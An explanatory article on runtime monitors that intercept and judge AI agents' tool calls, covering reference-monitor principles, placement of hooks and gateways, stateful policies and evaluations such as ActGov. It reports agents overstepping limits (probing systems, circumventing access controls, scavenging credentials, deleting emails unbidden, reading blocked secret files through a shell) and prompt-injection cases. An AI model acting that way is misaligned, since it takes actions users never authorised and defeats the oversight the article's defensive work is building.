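# Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents

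## Agents, tool calls and the monitor that checks them

Runtime policy enforcement is a method of controlling AI agents while they work. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions for actions such as reading an inbox, querying a database, running a program or transferring money. A separate program, the monitor, intercepts each action the model proposes before it takes effect. It checks the action against a policy, a set of rules about what the agent may do in which circumstances, and then allows or blocks it. Security engineers developed this design in the early 1970s for shared computers, where the threat was a user who could write and run programs.

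### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program, the harness, which feeds it information and carries out its requests. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a similar arrangement for the coding agent Codex, whose harness contains the agent loop and the code that executes tool calls.

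A refund shows the steps. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, an account of a policy engine developed largely at Google, imagine a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. Suppose the agent has three tools: `list_transactions` returns the recent payments on the user's account, `send_money` pays a given amount to a given recipient, and `send_email` sends a message. The first turn goes like this:

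1. The harness assembles the context: the user's request, the descriptions of the three tools, and the record of earlier calls, which is still empty.
2. The model reads the context and returns a tool call, here a request to run `list_transactions`.
3. The harness runs the function and receives the bank's answer.
4. The harness adds the answer to the context, and the next turn begins.

Suppose the list shows one incoming payment from last week, $40 from a neighbour named Dana. On the second turn, the model proposes a `send_money` call for $40 to Dana, and the harness makes the payment. On the third turn, the model reports that the task is done. The trace of the run is the ordered record of these calls and their results.

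Listing the transactions does not change the account, but sending money has a side effect, a change outside the agent that the harness cannot undo by going back a step. Reading still matters for safety because a tool's output becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next call.

A check could go at several points in this loop, but the natural place for a monitor is between steps 2 and 3, when the call exists as a tool name with definite arguments but has not yet run. A filter that screens documents before the model reads them would have to work without knowing what the model will do with them, and an alarm on the log would go off only after the money had been sent. Some systems intercept at a lower level. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor for software engineering agents that checks system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and blocks the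 forbidden ones before they take effect.

### How an agent goes wrong

Tiffany and colleagues use the term "rogue action" for a tool call that departs from what the user intended. Attackers cause some rogue actions, mainly through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary to the user. The document contains an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and send internal data to an outside address. The model receives this instruction in the same context as the user's request and may act on it. In the refund task, a stranger could send the user one cent with a note containing an instruction to forward $2,000 to another account, and `list_transactions` would put the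 note into the model's context.

An agent can also take rogue actions without an attacker's involvement. It may drift from its objective over a long task. It may misread a tool's output, for instance by mistaking an outgoing payment to a shop for an incoming one and sending the shop a refund it isn't owed. Or it may work around an obstacle in a way the user would never have approved.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how often this improvisation turns unsafe. They gave agents routine tasks in a software environment that simulated ordinary faults, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a web page that returns a 404 error, with no hostile input. Of 2,000 runs with such a fault, 1,297 (about 65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. Agents probed systems they had no reason to access, circumvented access controls and sent unsolicited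 emails, and in half of the cases they did not report the behaviour to the user. Raising the models' reasoning effort did not make unsafe behaviour less frequent.

During preparation of the study, an agent had to fetch a text file from a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent wrote a script to guess other addresses on the site, then found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file in its repositories. One file contained a well-known AI safety benchmark, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account running the agent, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

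The 65% figure applies to deliberately faulty environments and mostly to GPT-5, which newer models have replaced, so it is a poor estimate of how often current agents misbehave in ordinary use. The study does show that a defence aimed only at attackers would miss a large class of failures.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the monitor

The easiest remedy is to write the rule into the prompt. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, did so in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue recalls asking the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses older context to make room, and the instruction was lost. The agent started deleting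 emails. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

A rule in the prompt is only part of the text the model reads. Injected text can contradict it, the model can misjudge whether it applies, and, as in Yue's case, it can drop out of the context. Palumbo and colleagues therefore class such instructions as a best-effort heuristic with no guarantee of compliance. Their design treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and enforces policy entirely outside it.

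If a monitor had enforced Yue's rule, it would have blocked every deletion until it had a record of Yue's approval, regardless of what remained in the model's context. But OpenClaw was working through terminal commands, so the monitor would have had to recognise a mass deletion inside a line of shell code, which is much harder than recognising a call to a tool named `delete_email`.

It can make sense to put the policy in both the agent's context and the monitor. Tiffany and colleagues' engine adds the policy to the context so that the model can plan calls that the monitor will allow. If the model doesn't follow that copy, or the copy is no longer in the context, the monitor still applies its own.

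### The reference monitor

The model for this kind of monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to be able to share a computer and write their own programs on it. The report set out the concept of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the user may do. It set three requirements for this mechanism.

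First, the mechanism must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some programs, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. This requirement is difficult to meet for agents because one tool call can contain many actions. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the input and output boundary of the agent's environment, notes that monitors at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls can check only the actions an agent declares. That is enough for the three refund tools, since every effect is a declared call. But if the agent also had a tool that runs arbitrary Python on a machine holding the bank credentials, it could pay anyone while such a monitor received only a request to run some code.

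Second, the mechanism must be tamper-proof. An agent that can edit files could tamper with the monitor, because the monitor's program and policy are files too. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, requires protection for both the monitor and the dispatch path, the code that hands an approved call to the tool. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover any policy that authorises the agent to modify the policy itself.

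Third, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, which violated the first requirement. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including supporting software, and testers had already broken into it.

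Current work tries to meet the third requirement with mathematical proof. Agenra and *Tether* (2026), a monitor for terminal agents, both use Lean for the part that evaluates the policy. Lean is a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. Many production harnesses use a guard model, a second language model that judges the proposed action, but such a model cannot meet the requirement in Anderson's sense.

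Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the first requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They picture a wall around each object, with a guard at a door in the wall. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the remembered result must be updated if the authority changes. This warning applies to AgentBouncer, which stores its guard model's decisions and reuses them for repeated requests during the rest of a run. Reusing a decision is sound only as long as the reasons for it still hold.

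### Deciding, enforcing and trusting

A monitor decides whether a call is acceptable and enforces that decision by stopping refused calls from running. Anderson's second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), separates these two jobs into an authorisation mechanism, which represents what each user may do, and controlled execution, which holds running programs to those permissions. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* likewise separates the specification of access rights from the reference monitor that enforces them.

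In Tiffany and colleagues' system, the engine decides whether a tool call is allowed and the harness enforces that decision. Before each call, the harness passes the tool's name and proposed arguments to a function, `can_advance`, which returns a yes or a no, with a reason for any refusal, and changes nothing. The harness then runs the call or withholds it. If the call runs, the harness passes the result to a second function, `advance`, so that later decisions can take it into account. A policy has no effect if the harness skips the check, so the researchers state as an assumption that nothing can bypass the harness or their hook into it.

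*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes the deciding part by defining a monitor as a triple (μ₀, *mdecide*, *mnext*). The monitor starts in state μ₀. The function *mdecide* takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The function *mnext* takes the current state and a label for the agent's latest step, and returns the updated state. In the simplest example, the state is the set of tools the agent may currently use. A trusted input can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted content removes certain tools. In the refund example, such a monitor could withdraw `send_money` as soon as the agent had read a stranger's payment note. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop the refund if the note came in the same list as Dana's payment.

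Security engineers call a component "trusted" when the security guarantee depends on it, whether or not it is reliable. Palumbo and colleagues trust the code that intercepts actions, the mechanism that records which earlier events may have influenced those actions, and the monitor that evaluates the rules. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user wants. The main attraction of the approach is that the language model doesn't have to be trusted, so the monitor can block a payment without anyone knowing why the model proposed it.

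The list of trusted components can still be long. Agenra relies on the application to describe its tools, classify its data sources and issue approvals correctly. It also relies on the compiler beneath its proved core. If an attacker takes over an address directory that the policy treats as reliable, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and still let a message go to the wrong address. Likewise, in the refund example, a monitor that compares the proposed payment with the output of `list_transactions` will approve a payment to the wrong person if the bank's interface names the wrong sender.

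Saltzer and Schroeder offer two further principles for deciding how much the policy should permit. Under least privilege, every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They argue that this default makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule that should have granted access causes a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a faulty prohibition lets the access through and may go unnoticed in normal use. For the refund, least privilege means that the agent can only read last week's transactions and make a single payment of $40 to Dana, and cannot use `send_email`.

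## Why permissions fixed at design time are not enough

A fixed permission is one that a developer or administrator sets before the agent starts work. It stays the same regardless of what the user asks for or what the agent has done so far. The simplest kind is an allowlist, which names the tools the agent may call and denies everything else. A more detailed kind also limits the arguments to those calls. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives the example of a rule that lets an agent process a refund only if the amount is below 500.

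Such grants work well for ordinary software. A payroll program has one purpose, which its developers know when they set its permissions. They also write the code that determines the order of its actions. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an article by Amazon Web Services engineers, says that applications relied on this kind of code to keep actions in the right sequence and data up to date, so access controls could treat each action as an independent event. An agent's model chooses the tools, arguments and order as it runs, so permissions can no longer rely on that code.

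### The same call in two different tasks

Tiffany and colleagues compare the refund with another request to the same agent, "summarize my inbox". A `send_money` call is correct for the refund, but during the inbox summary it is theft. A permission fixed in advance applies to both tasks, so it must either allow the call and leave the summary open to theft, or forbid it and make refunds impossible.

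Permissions are hard to fix at design time because these agents are so general. The website of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email, opens by advertising that it clears the inbox, sends emails, manages the calendar and checks the user in for flights (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). An agent that does all this needs standing permission to delete and send emails, so it holds that permission even when the user only wants a summary.

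Even an agent with a narrow job may act outside it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. Its permissions may cover both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which has legal consequences and is outside the agent's task. Conventional invoice software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals, and an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, but the agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and go ahead. OpenAI concludes that a valid credential gives access to a system without establishing which actions there are authorised.

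A separate allowlist for each task can leave out `send_money` during the inbox summary. This protects the summary but leaves the refund exposed.

### Values the agent learns during the run

The tightest allowlist that permits the refund contains `list_transactions` and `send_money`. It blocks `send_email`, but as Tiffany and colleagues point out, it also lets the agent send any amount to any account. Argument limits set in advance cannot restrict the payment to the right recipient and amount, because the user asked for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", and nobody can write Dana's name or the $40 into a rule until the agent has read the transactions.

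An agent can also choose the wrong value by mistake, without an attacker's involvement. In one of AWS's scenarios, an agent looks up a customer's account number but passes a different, hallucinated one to a `transfer_funds` tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a similar case, adapted from incidents inside the company. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. The user did want the agent to be able to cancel a job, but the agent erred in how it chose which one.

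A rule that checks only the call would not help, however carefully it was written. Suppose the user asks for the refund on two occasions. In run A, the agent looks up the account and finds Dana's payment. In run B, someone else sent the money, but the agent skips the lookup and takes Dana's name and the $40 amount from an old email about a shared dinner.

| | Earlier steps | Proposed call | Right verdict |
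|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | `list_transactions` returned $40 from Dana | `send_money`, $40 to Dana | allow |
| Run B | no lookup | `send_money`, $40 to Dana | block |

A policy that takes only the proposed call as input makes the same decision in both runs, because the call is the same. Allowing the call gives the wrong person $40 in run B, and blocking it prevents a legitimate refund in run A. This holds whether the policy is a one-line limit, a thousand conditions or a trained classifier. Even a policy that decides at random allows the call with the same probability in both runs. Adding the user's task as an input doesn't help, because the task is also the same. The policy can decide differently in the two runs only if it also takes the earlier steps as input.

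Blocking the call in run B would make sense even if the agent had guessed correctly, because nothing in the run supported the payment. A refusal also does little harm if the agent can run `list_transactions` and try again.

AWS applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical banking agent. A call to rebalance portfolio 8821 by $15,000 is refused at the start of a session and again after the agent has fetched only the client's profile, but the same call is allowed once the agent has also loaded the portfolio. AWS had to extend its policy language, Cedar, to express this rule. According to *Temporal policies*, the documentation for the extension, standard Cedar policies are stateless and consider only the current request.

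A developer could make a fixed permission safer by changing the tool. Suppose the bank offered a `refund_payment` function that took the number of an incoming transaction, filled in the sender and the amount itself, and refused to refund the same transaction twice. A fixed permission to call that function would be much safer than one to call `send_money`. But the decision to allow a refund would still depend on earlier events, which the function would look up in the bank's records instead of the trace. Someone would also have to build such a function for every action that needs one, and one of the benchmarks that Tiffany and colleagues used gives agents more than 600 tools.

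### Harmless calls that add up

Sometimes each call is acceptable but the combination is harmful. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Reading a customer's record changes nothing, and sending a message is routine. Together they could let private data leave the company, for instance if an attacker hides an instruction in a support request. OpenAI therefore advises security teams to review each capability alone and in combination with others.

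The text of a message is not always enough to determine whether an agent should be allowed to send it. An email that quotes a price of $4,180 is an ordinary reply if the figure came from the public price list, but a leak if it came from another customer's confidential contract. The two tool calls can be identical, so the policy has to depend on the figure's source.

Checking each action separately also fails to limit the total amount when an agent repeats an action. AWS gives the example of a runaway agent that executes dozens of trades in a loop. Each trade passes its own check, but the total exposure exceeds the firm's risk limit. One rule for AWS's banking agent caps trades at $60,000 per session. After trades of $15,000 and $22,000, the total is $37,000. The monitor has to block a further trade of $30,000 because it would bring the total to $67,000, although the cap would have allowed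 the same trade at the start of the session.

Lowering the limit on each trade does not replace a cap on the total. With a limit of $1,000, an agent in a loop can still pass $60,000 on its sixty-first trade, and the client cannot make a legitimate trade of $5,000. Similarly, Brooker wants a guarantee that each order gets only one refund and that it never exceeds the purchase price, but a rule that checks whether the amount is below 500 would repeatedly approve a refund of 499 for the same order.

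Two calls can also contradict each other. In another of AWS's scenarios, an agent approves an insurance claim and denies it within seconds. An agent that handles claims needs permission for both actions, and either would be unremarkable on its own.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A call to `send_money` names its action, and a rule can check the recipient and amount in the arguments. When a tool runs arbitrary Python, the rule has only the text of a program to check. Tiffany and colleagues note that checking whether such a program matches the user's intent requires program analysis, which rules about arguments cannot do. Permission to use the tool therefore amounts to permission for everything that the machine and its credentials allow.

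An agent can also use a broad tool to get around restrictions on its narrower ones. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses a data-theft attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's coding tool Antigravity. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tools could not open files on a project's ignore list, which often contain passwords. The model tried to read one of these files with two such tools and failed, then printed it with a shell command.

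Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. When a user turns it on, Claude Code drops any standing permission for unrestricted shell access or for running any script in languages such as Python. Many users had set up these permissions for convenience, but leaving them active would let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier. Narrow permissions, such as one for running a code formatter, stay active. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous permissions is bound to be incomplete.

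### Permitted actions that went wrong

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a remote code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model that took initiative the user did not intend.

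The deletion and the upload succeeded, so the agents must have had the access they needed. For the migrations, Anthropic reports only the attempt. Its adapted version of the branch case shows why access was a poor guide to what the user had authorized. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, used a pattern to select the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Developers often delete remote branches, and an agent that helps them may well need to do so too. The same command would have been correct if the agent had asked and the user had agreed.

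An agent can also use a credential issued for one task in another. In another adapted case, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, searched configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. Someone had presumably issued those tokens for a legitimate purpose, but the service that accepts a token generally cannot check whether the agent is using it for that purpose.

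Yue's inbox fits the same pattern, since the agent needed to be able to delete mail once Yue approved its suggestions. The screenshots Willison describes include a command, under the comment "Nuclear option", to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue had granted the access the command needed, and Yue's approval would have made it legitimate.

PC Gamer quotes Yue as blaming overconfidence after weeks of successful tests. The OECD reports that hundreds of emails were lost, but this is uncertain because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

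### The case for withholding tools

Read-only access would have protected the inbox. The agent could still have suggested what to delete, and Yue could have deleted it by hand. An agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have, even if nobody predicts what the model will try or recognises an attack. Brooker calls controlling which tools an agent can reach the simplest way to constrain it.

Developers can also rule out some dangerous combinations before the run starts. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it fetch private data and send it out. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of such attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until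 one succeeds, and advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. In later posts, Willison adds that external communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
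- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changes of any kind, so the rule also covers attacks that delete files or move money rather than steal data.

Meta considers three ways to restrict an email assistant. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it cannot summarise messages from strangers. If it has no access to private data, it can run only in something like a test environment. If it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, it can read everything but can no longer answer strangers on its own. The refund agent also has all three properties, because it reads payment notes written by strangers, has access to the user's account and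 can send money. Meta's rule therefore requires validation, which a monitor could arguably provide by comparing each payment with the transaction list.

The Rule of Two addresses prompt injection, and Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An email assistant that reads only trusted mail satisfies the rule and can still empty the inbox. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, an agent can browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Allowing such changes makes the rule more useful, but enforcing them requires a record of what the agent has done.

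### What withholding costs

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits connections to the outside world. It disables agent mode and deep research, restricts web browsing to cached pages and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. OpenAI recommends it only for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. These restrictions do not guarantee that data stays in. An injected instruction can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file, and apps that remain enabled may let data out. Willison nevertheless welcomed the setting because its limits are deterministic and do not depend on the judgement of another AI system.

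Allowlists written for each task can also make legitimate tasks fail. Tiffany and colleagues had a model write such allowlists, and in one task the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model left out `send_email` on the grounds that the user had not asked for any emails and the tool carried a severe risk of data theft. One item on the list required a reply, so the task failed. Because an allowlist grants a tool for the whole task with any arguments, a cautious author has good reason to leave out sensitive tools. On long tasks, these allowlists also blocked only about half as many attacks as the researchers' stateful policies.

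Strict controls that make legitimate work difficult may also push users to less governed alternatives, OpenAI warns. Claude Code offers a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from the rest of the machine, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because users must configure each new capability. Users can instead set a flag that turns off every permission prompt, which requires no maintenance but offers no protection.

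### Fixed permissions as the outer limit

These costs are a reason to keep fixed permissions fairly broad and make the finer decisions during the run, but not to abandon fixed permissions. If a call needs approval from both the fixed permissions and the runtime policy, the runtime policy can only narrow what the agent may do, so a mistake in it cannot allow a call that the fixed permissions forbid.

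The evaluation by Tiffany and colleagues shows how much a stateful monitor can depend on this outer limit. Their policy engine could not usefully evaluate arbitrary programs, so in the benchmark with over 600 tools they denied every agent the tool for running Python, including the agents under the engine. This sacrificed a handful of tasks that would have used the tool. They also required rules on which terminal commands the agent could run, for example only the search program `grep`.

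Limits on credentials work the same way. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can read belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An agent with only such credentials could not have used them to attempt a migration on a live database. In August 2026, after Anthropic published strong test results for auto mode, Willison still wanted a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

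The bank could issue the refund agent a credential that permits payments of up to $200 a day and gives no access to the account's settings. Within that limit, the runtime policy would check whether a $40 payment to Dana is the one the user asked for. If a legitimate refund came to $300, the agent would have to stop. In such cases, OpenAI advises pausing and requesting a new decision or approval rather than silently broadening the agent's access.

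## How a call or a piece of code is intercepted and judged

A monitor can apply a runtime policy to the $40 payment to Dana only if it intercepts the call before the bank acts on it. The monitor's position determines which calls it can intercept and how much information it has about each one.

### Where the monitor sits

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out a specification for runtime monitors and compares four positions for them: a gateway in front of the tools, a hook inside the harness, the operating system, and the service of the company that hosts the agent. The comparison rests on reasoning about each design, not on tests. In the refund example, the same payment would look quite different from each position:

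| Position | What reaches the monitor when the agent pays Dana |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of the tools | the `send_money` call with its recipient and amount, and earlier calls in the session |
| Hook inside the harness | the same call, plus the user's request and the whole conversation |
| Operating system | a connection to the bank's server and some encrypted data |
| Service of the agent's vendor | whatever the vendor passes on |

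A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools. It forwards the calls the policy allows and refuses the rest. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such requests, so a developer can often install a gateway just by changing the address the agent sends its calls to. The gateway also receives each tool's declared parameters, so it can reject a call whose arguments do not fit them. The agent's code cannot bypass the gateway as long as there is no other network route to the tools. If the gateway breaks down, calls fail instead of going through unchecked.

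A gateway misses anything that does not pass through it, including direct database connections, local files and shell commands. It also doesn't receive the user's request unless the harness sends it at the start of the session. Without the request, it can hardly tell Dana's refund from a theft that happens while the agent is summarizing an inbox. The gateway therefore depends on the harness to report the request correctly. It also depends on whoever configures the network.

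A hook inside the harness, such as Tiffany and colleagues' `can_advance`, is code that runs just before each tool function. It can read the user's request, the conversation and any stored memory, and it can cover local files and shell commands as well as remote tools. But it depends on correct integration, and someone may add a tool later without connecting it to the hook. For this reason, Errico rates hooks as easier to bypass than gateways.

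The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) released as open source in April, supplies such hooks. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, it attaches to the extension points of existing agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, so developers do not have to rewrite their agents. To support the case for the toolkit, Microsoft cites an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, more than a quarter of the adversarial prompts succeeded.

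Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as middleware inside the application, without the isolation that an operating system provides. It also warns that if a developer connects the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults guards against this kind of mistake. The toolkit has a strict mode that denies any action that no rule allows, and it also denies a call if an error occurs during evaluation.

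*AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds the harness around the check from the start instead of adding hooks to an existing one. The model can only propose actions, and the application that hosts the agent authorises them. The paper claims no formal safety guarantee.

A monitor in the operating system can check system calls, as AgentBouncer does. Code in any programming language has to make these calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start a program or connect to another machine. Linux lets administrators attach small checking programs to the kernel through a mechanism called eBPF. The monitor depends on the kernel and the machine's administrators, but it does not need the agent's developers to connect every tool to it. Errico gives monitoring at this level the highest rating for resistance to bypass.

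But a system call carries little information about an action's purpose. When the agent pays Dana, the kernel receives a request to connect to the bank's server, followed by encrypted data that could just as well be a request for the transaction list. A kernel monitor can enforce a rule like "never connect to this address", but it cannot check whether a payment matches what the user asked for. Errico concludes that a kernel monitor cannot meet the specification on its own and should serve as a backstop to another monitor.

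Customers of a hosted agent such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot do not control the network, the code or the machine, so they can enforce their own policy only if the vendor's service consults it before each tool call. Errico's specification requires the vendor to wait for the answer before the tool has any effect. The vendor must send at least the tool, the operation, its parameters, the user and the session, and must offer a setting that denies the call if no answer arrives in time. The customer still has to trust the vendor to do this for every tool. If the vendor's service doesn't consult the customer's policy, the customer can check calls only at tools it runs itself.

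No single position combines full coverage with full context. For a company that hosts its own agents, Errico suggests a harness hook for context, a gateway for tools that use a protocol such as MCP, and a kernel monitor for fixed prohibitions.

### What the policy knows about a call

After stopping a call, the monitor has to describe it to the policy. Errico defines an action as

*a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*),

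where *t* is the tool, *op* the operation, *p* the parameters, *id* the identity, *ctx* the context of the session and *ts* the time. For the refund, the parameters are $40 and Dana's account. The identity covers the person who gave the task, the service account whose credentials the agent uses, the particular agent session and the privileges that go with them. The context includes the user's original request, the earlier actions and their results, and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.

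In Errico's specification, a policy maps an action and its context to one of five verdicts: allow the call, deny it, modify its parameters, ask a person for approval, or defer it. Deferral suspends a call when the available information doesn't support a decision. Errico gives the example of an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, which might be legitimate but doesn't clearly follow from the user's request.

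Some fields in such a description are more reliable than others because they come from different sources. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a rule on discounts uses the customer's tier and the size of the order. The model writes the order size as an argument, but it cannot invent or change the tier, which comes from the user's login token.

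Other fields are estimates. Errico's context can include a "semantic distance", a score for how far an action has drifted from the user's request. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* gives a rule that forbids a call when a classifier's confidence that a message contains violence is above 0.7. The policy engine applies such a threshold exactly, but the verdict can still be wrong if the score is inaccurate.

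Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, try to limit how much a verdict depends on estimates. Their monitor reduces each call and its context to a fixed set of records, each with a small number of possible values. Five of them give an idea of the set:

| Record | What it covers | How the monitor obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_allowed` | whether the task's permissions include the tool | computes it from structured data |
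| `pending_obligation` | whether an earlier step still requires the user's approval | computes it from structured data |
| `arg_provenance` | where an argument came from | has a language model choose from a fixed list |
| `trusted_endpoint` | whether an outside destination is trusted | combines other records |
| `binding_valid` | whether the actual target matches the intended one | combines other records |

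Suppose the refund agent proposes the $2,000 transfer that a stranger demanded in a payment note. `tool_allowed` has the same value as for Dana's refund, because the task needs `send_money`. `arg_provenance` differs because the stranger's account number came from the text of a note. `binding_valid` probably differs too.

ActGov checks these records against a policy with three layers. The first limits the agent to the tools and resources that the user's task needs. The second prohibits certain actions in every task, such as outbound network actions derived from untrusted content. The third sets conditions for doubtful cases, such as when an argument's origin is uncertain. A call runs only if it stays within the first layer's limits and violates nothing in the other two.

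The same records always lead to the same verdict. But a language model supplies some of those records, and the researchers acknowledge that this step depends on how well the model understands the text. If the model classified the stranger's note as a trusted source, ActGov would apply its rules correctly to a false record.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases in settings such as banking and office work. AgentDyn has 560, and its tasks often require the agent to take legitimate targets from outside content that also contains malicious instructions. The researchers built the policies from half of the cases and tested them on the other half. With ActGov, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn.

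The attacks seldom worked even without a defence, with success rates between 3.1% and 11.1%, and ActGov also stopped some legitimate work:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with ActGov | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with ActGov |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% → 0.0% | 85.7% → 71.4% |
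| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AgentDyn, ActGov prevented about eight successful attacks per hundred attacked runs but caused about seventeen task failures per hundred ordinary runs. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for an agent that moves money but not for one that sorts newsletters.

Enforcement reduces task completion much more when the tasks are unfamiliar. The DeepSeek agent completed only 10.0% of its ordinary tasks on AgentDyn under the AgentDojo policies, and 22.4% on AgentDojo under the AgentDyn policies. No attack succeeded in either case, but a monitor that blocks nearly everything would have the same result.

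Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a monitor that works mainly from the text of a call's arguments. A hook in the harness suspends each call and sends it to a separate gateway, which processes it in three stages:

1. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, however deeply they are nested. If there is too much to extract, it flags the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for seven kinds of danger, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input, access to password files and leaks of personal data. The content counts for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name does not make a dangerous call look safe.
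3. It checks the call against policies that define acceptable arguments for each tool.

The verdict is "allow" for calls of low or medium risk, "block" for calls that violate a policy, and "pending" for calls of high or critical risk. A pending call goes to a person, who can inspect the arguments and the reasons for the warning. The agent stops completely while it waits, for up to five minutes.

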